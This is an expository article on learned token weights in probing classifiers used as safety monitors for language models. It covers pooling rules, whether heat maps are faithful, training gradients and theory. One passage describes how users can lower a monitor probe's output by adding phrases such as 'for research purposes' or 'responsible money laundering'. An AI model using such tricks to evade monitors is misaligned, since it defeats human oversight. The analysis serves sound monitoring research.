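# Learned token weights in probing classifiers, and what they explain

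## Probes, pooling and what counts as a faithful explanation

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network while the network itself stays fixed. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent, and companies now also run them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe for text must combine many words into one verdict. Some probes learn how much weight to give each word, and these weights can be shown over the text as a heat map. Whether the heat map counts as an explanation depends on what it is supposed to explain.

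### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each. A text of 500 tokens yields 500 activations at that layer, or about four million numbers.

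Most current language models compute the activation at each token from that token and all the tokens before it. In "the film was not good", the activation at "good" can therefore reflect the "not", but the activation at "not" cannot reflect the "good", which comes later. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, add that each activation holds this earlier context in a compressed and filtered form, so a probe that reads many positions can recover information that no single position retains.

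### Training a probe on a frozen model

The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations to predict the image's class, without letting the probe's training change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same machine. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they listed, improving at almost every step.

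That fall reflects a change with depth in how easily a linear classifier can extract information about the picture, which is what a probe measures. As Alain and Bengio point out, no layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked. A low score may only mean that the information is in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

To train a probe on text, a researcher collects texts with labels such as "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the language model, and stores the activations at one layer. The probe has a vector θ, as long as an activation, and a constant b. For an activation a, it computes the dot product θ·a, adds b, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts θ and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. It does not change the language model's parameters, which is what "frozen" means. An operator then picks a threshold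 and acts on any text whose probability exceeds it. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes six orders of magnitude less computation than using a second language model as the monitor.

### One label, many activations

Each text has one label but hundreds of activations, so someone has to choose a pooling rule that reduces them to one output. The token score vᵢ = θ·aᵢ, which omits the constant b, is the probe's evidence from token i for or against the class. Three fixed pooling rules are common. The last column shows the result of each for a made-up text with token scores 0.2, −0.4, 3.0 and 0.4.

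| Rule | Output of the probe | Weight on each token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n | 1/n on every token | 0.8 |
| Last token | vₙ | 1 on the last token, 0 elsewhere | 0.4 |
| Maximum | max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) | 1 on the highest-scoring token, 0 elsewhere | 3.0 |

Each rule is a guess about where the evidence lies. If twelve neutral tokens with score 0 are added before the example and the other scores stay the same, the mean drops to 0.2 and the other two outputs do not change. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off between the mean, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, and the maximum, which picks up such a signal but also reacts to outliers. The last token is used because its activation depends on everything before it and may therefore hold a summary.

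Pooling before scoring gives the same result as pooling after scoring for the mean, but not generally for the maximum. Because a dot product is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same number as averaging the token scores. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score, which belongs to one identifiable token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the largest value in each dimension of the activations separately. The resulting vector may not match any token's activations, so there is no token score to show on a heat map.

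Comparing rules requires a few measures of accuracy.

- AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the classifier wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that it misses.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but the false positive and false negative rates do, so a probe with a respectable AUROC can still detect poorly at a strict threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of only 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

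The choice of fixed rule matters more for some concepts than for others. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, holding the texts, the layer and the training method constant. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, reached a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap is small partly because the average includes six easy concepts on which every rule does well. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

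No fixed pooling rule is best everywhere. The research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which concerns corporate sustainability, the last token did best on environmental content and the maximum did best on social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The vector θ came from last-token activations only, so this result shows that a vector fitted at one position transfers badly to the others, but not that the maximum is a bad rule for a probe trained with it.

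If the right pooling rule varies with the data, one might let training find it. The usual tool is the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Language models use the softmax inside their layers, in an operation called attention. For each token, the layer computes softmax weights over the tokens up to that point and mixes in a weighted average of their vectors. An attention probe also uses softmax weights, with one learned vector that sets the token weights and another that sets the token scores. The probe is a separate classifier trained after the model, so its weights are not the model's own attention weights, and the model never used them.

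### Faithful and plausible explanations

People have long read attention weights as explanations, and others have long disputed the practice. The vocabulary for judging it comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. It can have either property without the other.

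Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shows a heat map with each output. The map highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with these maps because a sensible-looking map goes with a correct output, but the maps have no connection to how the system reached its decisions. They conclude that neither user performance nor human judgement of an explanation can establish that it is faithful. They also rule out comparison with human-marked evidence, because annotators mark what ought to matter and the system may have relied on something else. Nor do they accept that a method, such as attention, is interpretable by design without testing. They treat a heat map as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Because they expect no method to pass every test, they call for measuring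 degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency, one of the three, tests whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted tokens are kept. Comprehensiveness, another, tests whether the prediction changes when those tokens are deleted. If a text contains two threats, either of which would be enough to trigger a classifier, an explanation that highlights only one passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin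 and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the requirement of faithfulness itself rather than to measurement error. In their view, the requirement leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, and an evaluator has to decide that before choosing a test.

### Three things a token weight might explain

With a probe, it is unusually easy to leave the claim vague because two systems are involved, the language model and the classifier on top of it. Highlighting a word could be a claim about either system, or about the activations the model passes to the classifier.

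**Why did the probe give this output?** This question concerns only the classifier. The output of a probe that sums weighted token scores is the total of each token's weight times its score, with no hidden reasoning, so writing out the sum gives an exact and faithful answer. The weights alone give only part of that answer. A token with weight 0.6 and score 0 adds nothing to the output, while one with weight 0.1 and score 20 adds 2, yet a heat map of weights would show the first token as brighter.

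A probe's token weights are limited evidence of where in the text the information can be read. The information may be available at many positions, and the probe can succeed by weighting only one of them, so a low weight does not show that a token's activation lacks the information. A high weight also does not show that the word itself expresses the information. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, made this point about an older kind of network, in which every hidden state depends on the entire input, so the weight belongs to the word in its context. In a current language model, a large weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it. The probe may also be detecting something other than what its label suggests. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds by recognising individual words, because particular words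 tend to belong to particular categories.

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the two separately and for different tasks, so a probe's good performance shows that activations correlate with a property but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property to make predictions. Alain and Bengio found that even the layers of an untrained network cut their probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Belinkov also describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues used probes to recover a property from models whose training task did not require it.

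In small cases, intervening on a model can establish whether it uses the information a probe can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities from the activations: the depth of nesting, a distance between brackets in the nested structure, and which bracket was open at the top of the stack. The models used only the last of these. Removing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket destroyed it.

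Evidence about token weights must be assessed separately for each of these questions, because a positive answer to one does not settle the others. Suppose a probe flags a request and puts most of its weight on the word "detonator". The arithmetic may confirm that this token produced the alarm, but activations elsewhere in the request may carry the same information, and the model may not use any of it when writing its reply. Learned weights can also make a probe a better detector while explaining little. A probe with plain mean pooling weights all tokens equally, yet its token scores exactly account for its output.

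## How a probe learns token weights separately from token scores

A probe that learns its own pooling rule can compute the token weights from the token scores, so that a token counts for more the more strongly it suggests the class, or it can use a separate vector trained for the weights. McKenzie and colleagues tried both designs, calling the first a softmax probe and the second an attention probe.

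### One vector or two

Take a text of n tokens and stack its activations in a matrix A, one row per token. Multiplying A by the vector θ gives the list of token scores v₁, …, vₙ. The output of the softmax probe, before the constant b and the conversion to a probability, is

f = softmax(Aθ/φ)ᵀ Aθ

The Aθ on the right is the list of token scores. The softmax turns the same list, divided by φ, into token weights, and the raised T means that each weight is multiplied by its own score and the products are added. If token i has the score vᵢ, its weight is αᵢ = exp(vᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/φ), and the output is Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. The researcher chooses φ, called the temperature, before training; McKenzie and colleagues used 5. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so the output is close to the mean score. As the temperature approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token,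 and the output approaches the maximum score.

The attention probe has a query vector θ_q and a value vector θ_v:

f = softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v

The probe uses the value vector to compute token i's score, vᵢ = θ_v·aᵢ. It uses the query vector to compute the token's query logit, sᵢ = θ_q·aᵢ, and takes a softmax over the logits to get the weights. For the Llama model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, adding the query vector increases the probe from 8,192 learned numbers to 16,384, not counting the constant.

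With θ_v = θ and θ_q = θ/φ, the attention probe is exactly the softmax probe. A softmax probe is therefore an attention probe whose query vector must point in the same direction as its value vector. Under this constraint, a token's weight always rises with its score, so the token with the strongest evidence against the class gets the smallest weight, and the output can never fall below the plain average of the same scores.

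Under plain averaging, many mildly reassuring tokens can outweigh one alarming token, but tied weights make this very hard. A token with score v adds v·exp(v/φ) to the output before division by the common total, where φ is the temperature. This quantity never goes below −φ/e, or about −0.37φ, because a more negative score also shrinks the token's weight. At a temperature of 1, a token with score +4 adds 218, and cancelling it takes 594 tokens at −1, the most effective negative score. Under plain averaging, it would take four. A higher temperature weakens the effect, and at 5, cancelling the same token takes only five tokens at −5.

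Tying the weights to the scores also links how sharply the probe weights tokens to how confident its output is. Doubling θ doubles every score, which sharpens the weights as much as halving the temperature would, but also scales up the output. In an attention probe, the length of the query vector affects only the weights.

The restriction is a particular problem for language models. In the request "a jammer for my research purposes", the stated purpose comes after "jammer", so the score at "jammer" cannot take it into account. Any correction has to come from later tokens, and tied weights suppress those tokens if their scores are negative.

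### A worked example with six tokens

Suppose a probe for dangerous requests reads those six words. (A jammer is a device that blocks radio signals.) The table uses made-up scores and query logits, and the softmax probe has a temperature of 1. A token's contribution is its weight times its score.

| Token | Score | Query logit | Mean probe: contribution | Softmax probe: weight | Softmax probe: contribution | Attention probe: weight | Attention probe: contribution |
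|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jammer | +4 | 1 | +0.67 | 0.943 | +3.774 | 0.133 | +0.530 |
| research | −2 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.002 | −0.005 | 0.361 | −0.721 |
| purposes | −2 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.002 | −0.005 | 0.361 | −0.721 |
| a, for, my (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| **Output** | | | **0** | | **+3.76** | | **−0.91** |

With b at zero, these outputs correspond to probabilities of 50%, 98% and 29% that the request is dangerous. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the weights alone account for the difference. At a temperature of 5, the softmax probe would return +0.95, which is less extreme but still indicates danger.

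Token weights are never negative, so a heat map of the attention probe's weights cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output, though a heat map of contributions can. "Research" and "purposes" had weights of 36% each and lowered the output by 1.44, while "jammer" had a weight of 13% and raised it by 0.53. Someone looking only at the weights could easily conclude that the probe had treated "research" as a sign of danger.

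McKenzie and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern in a trained probe. They coloured the words of two requests by what they call the attention score (the projection of each activation onto the query vector) and the concept score (its projection onto the value vector). In a request about money laundering, "money" and "launder" have the highest concept scores and also have high attention scores, and the probe classifies the request as high-stakes. In a request about a jammer, "jammer" has a high concept score, but "research" and "purposes" have the highest attention scores, and the probe classifies the request as low-stakes.

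A softmax probe could reproduce the laundering example, in which weights and scores agree, but not the jammer example, because it would have to give "jammer" the largest weight. These two examples show that a trained probe can separate weights from scores, but not how often it does. The attention scores are query logits, before the softmax. The softmax magnifies differences between them, so a token whose logit is higher by 2 gets 7.4 times the weight.

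The separation between weights and scores can help users mislead the probe. McKenzie and colleagues refer to the two examples when discussing prompts that mislead their probe, including prompts that describe wrongdoing in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". If some words reliably receive high weights and low scores, a user may be able to lower the probe's output by adding them to any request.

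### What a contribution measures

As in a mean probe, scoring the weighted average of the activations once gives the same total as adding up the contributions:

Σᵢ αᵢ(θ_v·aᵢ) = θ_v·(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ)

Sarfati and colleagues describe a probe as a pooling function followed by a readout, typically a linear layer, whereas McKenzie and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of token scores. The two descriptions are equivalent when the readout is linear. If the readout is a nonlinear network, individual tokens no longer have scores, so only their weights can be displayed.

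Even in the linear case, each token's contribution to the output depends on whether the constant b is included in the token scores. Because the weights sum to 1, adding b to every token's score has the same effect as adding it once to the output. A filler token whose score is 0 without b contributes b times its weight if b is included, and nothing otherwise. The table leaves b out of the scores.

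A token's contribution also differs from the change in output when the token drops out of the sum. If "jammer" drops out of the attention probe's sum, its 13% share of the weight goes to the other five tokens, mostly to "research" and "purposes". The output then falls by 0.75, from −0.91 to −1.66, although "jammer" contributed only 0.53. In general, dropping token i lowers the output by αᵢ(vᵢ − f)/(1 − αᵢ). A filler token with score 0 can therefore still affect the output, because its share of the weight dilutes the other tokens. Deleting a word from the text would also change the activations the model computes for all the later tokens.

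### How training moves the weights

Each text has only one label, and the query vector has to learn from it which tokens matter. The effect of a single query logit on the output determines how the vector learns.

Raising sᵢ slightly raises αᵢ at the rate αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) and lowers every other weight αⱼ at the rate αᵢαⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the scores and adding them up gives

∂f/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)vᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢαⱼvⱼ = αᵢ(vᵢ − f)

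Increasing a token's weight αᵢ raises the probe's output f if the token's score vᵢ is above f, and lowers it if the score is below. With the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the logit that sets the token's weight in proportion to (y − p)·αᵢ(vᵢ − f), where y is 1 for a dangerous text and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probability that the probe currently gives. Tokens that score above the output therefore gain weight in dangerous texts, while those that score below it gain weight in harmless texts.

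Suppose all the query logits in the six-token request start at zero. Each weight is then 1/6 and the output is 0, so the derivative is +0.67 for "jammer", −0.33 each for "research" and "purposes", and 0 for the fillers. If the label is "harmless", training lowers the logit of "jammer" and raises the logits of "research" and "purposes". A training set with many harmless requests of this kind could therefore produce a query vector that gives high weight to words with negative scores. But the probe cannot adjust each logit independently, because one query vector sets the logits of all tokens in all texts. Changing one token's logit also changes the logit of every token with a similar activation.

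Each token's score is compared with the current output, which need not be zero. At the logits in the table, where the output is −0.91, each filler has a derivative of +0.04. If the label were "dangerous", training would slightly increase the weight of "a", "for" and "my", because their score of 0 is closer to the right answer than −0.91 is. A token that carries no evidence can therefore gain weight by reducing the influence of other tokens.

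The factor αᵢ means that a token with almost no weight receives almost no push. A token with nearly all the weight also receives little push, because f is then almost equal to its score. A probe that starts with extreme weights is therefore slow to change them. In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention probe to predict whether a model that handles images and text had answered a question correctly. To reduce the risk of extreme weights, they divided each query logit by √d, where d is the number of entries in an activation. The dot product of two random vectors with entries around 1 in size is typically around √d in size, or about 90 when d is 8,192. Differences that large between logits would put practically all the weight on one token.

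Zeng and colleagues also point out that a query vector close to zero makes the initial weights almost uniform, so that the probe starts close to mean pooling. EleutherAI's implementation sets the query vector to exactly zero and the value vector to random numbers. It therefore starts as a mean probe, though one with an untrained value vector. From there, the query vector's first move depends on how the activations vary within each text. Since sᵢ = θ_q·aᵢ, the gradient of the output with respect to the query vector is

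∂f/∂θ_q = Σᵢ αᵢ(vᵢ − f)aᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀθ_v = Cθ_v

Here ā is the weighted average activation. The middle step uses the identity vᵢ − f = θ_v·(aᵢ − ā). It also subtracts ā from each activation, which doesn't change the result because the terms αᵢ(vᵢ − f) sum to zero. The matrix C is the covariance of the activations within the text, which measures how their dimensions vary together from token to token. With a zero query vector, every weight is 1/n and C is the ordinary covariance. The first gradient of f is therefore the within-text covariance multiplied by the value vector. If all tokens in a text have the same score, the gradient is zero, because reweighting them could not change the output.

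Across the training set, dangerous texts add their Cθ_v to the update and harmless texts subtract theirs. Suppose that half the texts are dangerous and the probe starts by giving every text a probability near 50%. The first update is then proportional to Dθ_v, where D is the average covariance in dangerous texts minus the average covariance in harmless texts. If activations vary from token to token in the same way in both classes, the two classes' contributions to the first update cancel out. Later updates come mostly from the texts that the probe still gets wrong.

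At the start, the gradient of the output with respect to the value vector is ā, so the value vector trains exactly as it would in a mean probe. While θ_v is random, Cθ_v points in an arbitrary direction, so the query vector's updates are not useful until the value vector has been partly trained. If both vectors started at zero, the query vector would not move until the value vector had. EleutherAI's optimiser, AdamW, rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so the query vector does not step exactly along Cθ_v.

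The same derivation connects the attention probe to covariance pooling, in which the readout acts on a covariance matrix instead of an average activation. For a small query vector, the attention probe's output is approximately the mean score plus θ_qᵀCθ_v, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Sarfati and colleagues also test covariance pooling, and say that it captures how activations fluctuate together across a text, in contrast to mean and attention pooling. The approximation makes the contrast with attention pooling less sharp, because near its starting point an attention probe already uses one number computed from the covariance matrix and the probe's two vectors.

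### Heads, position bias and a shared network

An attention probe with a single query vector has to divide one unit of weight among all the tokens. EleutherAI's version allows several heads, each with its own query and value vectors, and adds up their outputs:

f = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢvₕᵢ

*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) gave an early reason for using several sets of weights. One weighted average tends to focus on one part of a sentence, such as a related group of words, but a long sentence may have several parts that matter, like two clauses joined by "and".

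Several heads are of little use if they all learn the same weights, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They put the weights in a matrix W with one row per head and penalised the squared difference between WWᵀ and the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of WWᵀ measures how much two heads overlap, and the penalty pushes it towards 0. A diagonal entry reaches 1 only if its head puts all its weight on one token, so the penalty also favours concentrated weights. EleutherAI's probe starts every head with the same uniform weights. The heads can diverge because each head's first gradient is the covariance multiplied by its own random value vector.

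With several heads, a token's contribution is the sum over the heads of its weight times its score, and the total is still exact. The weights become harder to display. Lin and colleagues suggest drawing one heat map per head, or adding up each token's weights over all heads and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In a probe, the summed map can mislead, because a token with a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads and scores of +3 and −3 contributes nothing but may well be the brightest token in the text.

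In EleutherAI's code, each head has one query vector but a separate value vector for every class. A probe that sorts news stories by topic therefore uses the same token weights for sport as for business. Only the scores differ between topics, so a map of the weights cannot show which topic a word supported.

EleutherAI also adds a position bias. Each head learns one number w and adds w times the token's position to its query logit, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by exp(w × position). With w at 0.1, a token ten places later than another gets 2.7 times the weight if their activations give the same logit. As w grows without limit, all the weight moves to the last token, so the last-token probe is a limiting case of this design. A token near the end of a text may therefore have a high weight partly because of its position.

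Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through a small neural network (an MLP) before applying the query and value vectors. An MLP alternates matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero. Because the MLP processes each token separately, the probe's output is still a sum of weights times scores, and each token's contribution remains exact. But a token's score is no longer a projection of its activation onto a fixed direction, and the simpler probe's θ_v has no direct counterpart among the model's own activations. The query and value vectors are also applied to the same transformed activation, so the weights and scores share most of their learned parameters, although separate vectors produce them at the last step.

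The probe still takes little compute to run while a model is generating text. Each head outputs a ratio of two sums over tokens, Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ divided by Σ exp(sᵢ). A new token adds one term to each sum, so, as Kramár and colleagues note, the probe does not have to recompute the whole softmax.

### Where the design comes from

Learned pooling weights predate their use on large language models. In the earliest versions, the whole network was trained together, so it could adapt its hidden states to the pooling. Lin and colleagues pooled the hidden states of an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, for tasks such as classifying restaurant reviews. They drew the weights as heat maps and described each weight as the token's contribution to the sentence vector. That description is accurate, but a further network turned the vector into the final output, so that output was not a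 weighted sum of token scores like the output of a linear probe.

Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, used softmax weights to find the main word of a phrase in a system that works out which phrases refer to the same thing. They computed the weights from vectors that reflect the whole sentence, but used them to average word vectors that carry no context. A large weight in their system therefore meant that the word itself contributed heavily to the average, which is not the case in a probe on a language model.

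Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, learned weights for medical imaging with explanation as an explicit aim. Their data had one label for a whole collection of items, which poses the same difficulty as one label for many tokens. A diagnosis, for example, applies to a tissue slide but not to any particular patch of it. A classifier can score every item and then pool the scores, which identifies the decisive items, or it can pool the items into one vector and classify that, which earlier work had found more accurate. Ilse and colleagues took the second approach but learned the pooling weights, so that the weights could point to the decisive items. They acknowledged that these weights are not item scores and called them a proxy for such scores.

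How good a proxy the weights are depends on an assumption about the data. In the problem as Ilse and colleagues define it, a collection is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative otherwise. One malignant patch makes the collection positive, however many healthy patches it contains. Under that rule, it is reasonable to expect high weights on the positive items in a positive collection. The jammer request does not follow the rule, since "for research purposes" can change the verdict on the whole text, so a high weight in that text may mark evidence for or against a positive verdict.

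Ilse and colleagues computed their weights with a small network that included a nonlinear step. They reported that an earlier system, which used simple dot products, had done worse than taking the maximum. Later attention probes returned to a dot product, but they apply it to activations that a large model has already processed through many layers. Kramár and colleagues' probe includes an MLP, which reintroduces a nonlinear step.

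In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) applied learned weights to frozen models to find out what grammatical and semantic information the models of the time encoded at each position. Their probe received one or two marked phrases, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and had to predict a property, such as that the ice cream is the thing eaten. The probe reduced each activation to 256 numbers, pooled the tokens of each phrase using the softmax weighting of Lee and colleagues, and passed the result to a two-layer network.

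Tenney and colleagues pooled only within the marked phrase because, they argued, pooling over a whole sentence makes it hard to tell whether the information was in that phrase or spread over the rest of the sentence. This restriction partly settles where the information was, since the probe can use only the phrase's activations, although these may hold context from elsewhere. When a probe weights the tokens of an entire text instead, the learned weights are the only indication of which tokens it relied on.

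Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, introduced the formula with one query vector and one value vector, applied to a whole text, as a baseline for testing sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as combinations of a few features that people can hope to interpret. Classifiers built on these features had looked better than ordinary probes when the classifiers pooled over all tokens and the ordinary probes read only the last one. The attention probe let ordinary probes use all the tokens too, which removed more than half of the apparent advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a fair comparison and did not present the weights as an explanation.

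McKenzie and colleagues adopted this probe for monitoring and used it alongside the softmax probe, which they believed was new to activation probing. Shabalin and Belrose at EleutherAI then added the extra heads and the position bias. EleutherAI describes the attention probes of Kantamneni and colleagues as the earliest it knows of, and Kramár and colleagues also credit them with the single-head version. That credit is fair for the specific formula, but Tenney and colleagues had trained softmax token weights on frozen language models six years earlier.

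The 2025 formula has since become a standard option. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it in three training runs with different random starting points and averages the three outputs. A token's contribution to the averaged output is the average of its contributions in the three runs, but no single set of weights and scores produces that output. The paper also steers the model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. This vector is the one that scores the pooled activation, averaged over the three runs, and the query vectors are not used.

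## What theory says about when separate weighting helps

An attention probe with a query vector of zero is a mean probe, so the best possible attention probe is never less accurate than the best possible mean probe. A trained attention probe can still be less accurate, because it has to learn the query vector from a limited number of labelled texts. Whether the extra vector is worth learning depends largely on how the evidence is spread over the text.

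### One informative token among many

Take a dangerous text of S tokens in which one token carries all the evidence. The evidence raises that token's score by μ. Every token's score also contains random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from token to token. Mean pooling divides the evidence by S. The noise partly cancels in the average, but its standard deviation falls only to σ/√S, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

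(μ/S) / (σ/√S) = μ/(σ√S)

A probe that puts all its weight on the informative token has a ratio of μ/σ. This is √S times the ratio for the mean, or about 32 times for a text of 1,000 tokens and 949 times for one of 900,000.

A softmax can only approximate perfect selection, because it gives every token some weight. If the informative token's query logit exceeds the others by Δ, and the others are all equal, its weight is

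α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + S − 1)

At a lead of Δ = 8, e^Δ is 2,981, which is larger than 999, the number of other tokens in a sequence of 1,000, but much smaller than 899,999, the number in a sequence of 900,000. The token must have a lead of ln(S − 1) to hold half the weight in a sequence of S tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Weight at a lead of 8 | Lead needed for half the weight | Signal-to-noise ratio at a lead of 8 | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean |
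|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 6.9 | 1.00 μ/σ | 0.032 μ/σ |
| 30,000 | 9% | 10.3 | 1.00 μ/σ | 0.006 μ/σ |
| 900,000 | 0.3% | 13.7 | 0.95 μ/σ | 0.001 μ/σ |

The signal-to-noise ratio falls much less than the weight does, if the noise in the scores is unrelated to the query logits. At 900,000 tokens, the informative token has only 0.3% of the weight, but the noise from the other tokens almost cancels because there are so many of them.

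Dilution is still a problem, because the evidence now raises the output by only 0.3% of μ, compared with 75% in the short text, and a threshold chosen on short texts will miss it. A shift shared by all the scores in a text, perhaps because of its topic, does not cancel, since the weights add up to 1. A shared shift of 1% of μ would be about three times as large as the diluted evidence. Kramár and colleagues did find that attention probes can fail on very long inputs.

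Doubling the length of the query vector doubles every difference between logits. If the informative token's logit leads by 8, the lead becomes 16, which gives that token 91% of the weight among 900,000 tokens. This helps only if the informative token already has the highest logit, and in a long text some uninformative token may have a higher one by chance.

### How strong the evidence must be

How likely that is depends on the strength of the evidence. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) worked out how strong it has to be in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*. They study the attention probe's formula as a simplified attention layer and apply it to artificial data. A negative text contains only random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A positive text has the same noise plus a fixed signal of strength μ in R of its tokens, whose positions vary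 from text to text.

They compare the formula with two linear classifiers, one that reads the mean activation and one that concatenates all the activations and learns a separate vector for each position. In the limit of long texts, the performance of both depends on Rμ/√S, the signal-to-noise ratio above extended to R informative tokens. If this ratio grows without limit, the best possible error falls to zero. If it shrinks to zero, neither classifier can do better than always guessing the more common class.

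The attention formula works with a much weaker signal. With a fixed number of informative tokens, its best possible error falls to zero if μ stays above √(2 ln S) by some constant factor. This threshold is roughly the largest value that S noise terms produce by chance. For a million tokens it is 5.3, whereas the linear classifiers need a signal that is large compared with 1,000.

This advantage comes from selecting tokens and does not require separate vectors. In the proof, Barnfield and colleagues point the query and value vectors in the same direction and let the query vector grow without limit, so all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. A softmax probe with a temperature close to zero can do the same, as can a probe that takes the maximum score. Barnfield and colleagues did not include either among the comparison classifiers. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer selection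 to averaging when evidence is rare, but it does not justify learning the weights separately.

Barnfield and colleagues also tried replacing the softmax with a function that sets each token's weight between 0 and 1 using only that token's logit. The advantage disappeared, and the formula again needed a signal of order √S. About half the noise tokens have positive logits, and with such a function they all keep a substantial weight however strong the signal token is. In a softmax, one very high logit lowers the weight of every other token.

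### When one direction marks the token and another holds the answer

Separate vectors can help more when the feature that makes a token relevant differs from the evidence it carries. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) built such a task in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. The number to predict is one token's projection onto a direction v\*, plus noise. This relevant token changes position from text to text, but it can be identified by its raised average along a second direction, k\*, perpendicular to v\*.

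The paper's example is a question followed by an answer, where the task is to judge the sentiment of the answer only. Words in both may express sentiment and so have large projections onto v\*, but the k\* direction singles out the sentiment word in the answer.

With the correct k\* and v\*, the error of Marion and colleagues' predictor falls to the unavoidable noise as the number of dimensions grows, as long as the number of tokens grows more slowly. To make the mathematics tractable, they replaced the softmax with erf, an S-shaped function applied to each logit separately, so the theorem is about a close relative of the attention probe. They compare their predictor with the best linear predictor on the concatenated activations of all the tokens. If the relevant token is equally likely to be any of ten tokens and has half the noise variance of the others, this linear predictor captures only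 5% of the predictable variance. As texts get longer, it becomes no better than always predicting zero.

Even this task does not strictly require two vectors. A softmax probe at a low temperature could use a single vector, v\* with a small amount of k\* mixed in. The marker's strength grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so in the high-dimensional limit the relevant token's score would exceed the others by a large and almost constant amount. The constant b could subtract this amount from the output.

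Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, close this loophole by keeping the marker at a fixed strength as the dimension grows. They prove that in this setting, the attention formula with its query vector along k\* and its value vector equal to v\* has the lowest error any predictor could achieve, even one that knows both directions. Each token's weight in this solution equals the probability that it is the relevant token, given the activations.

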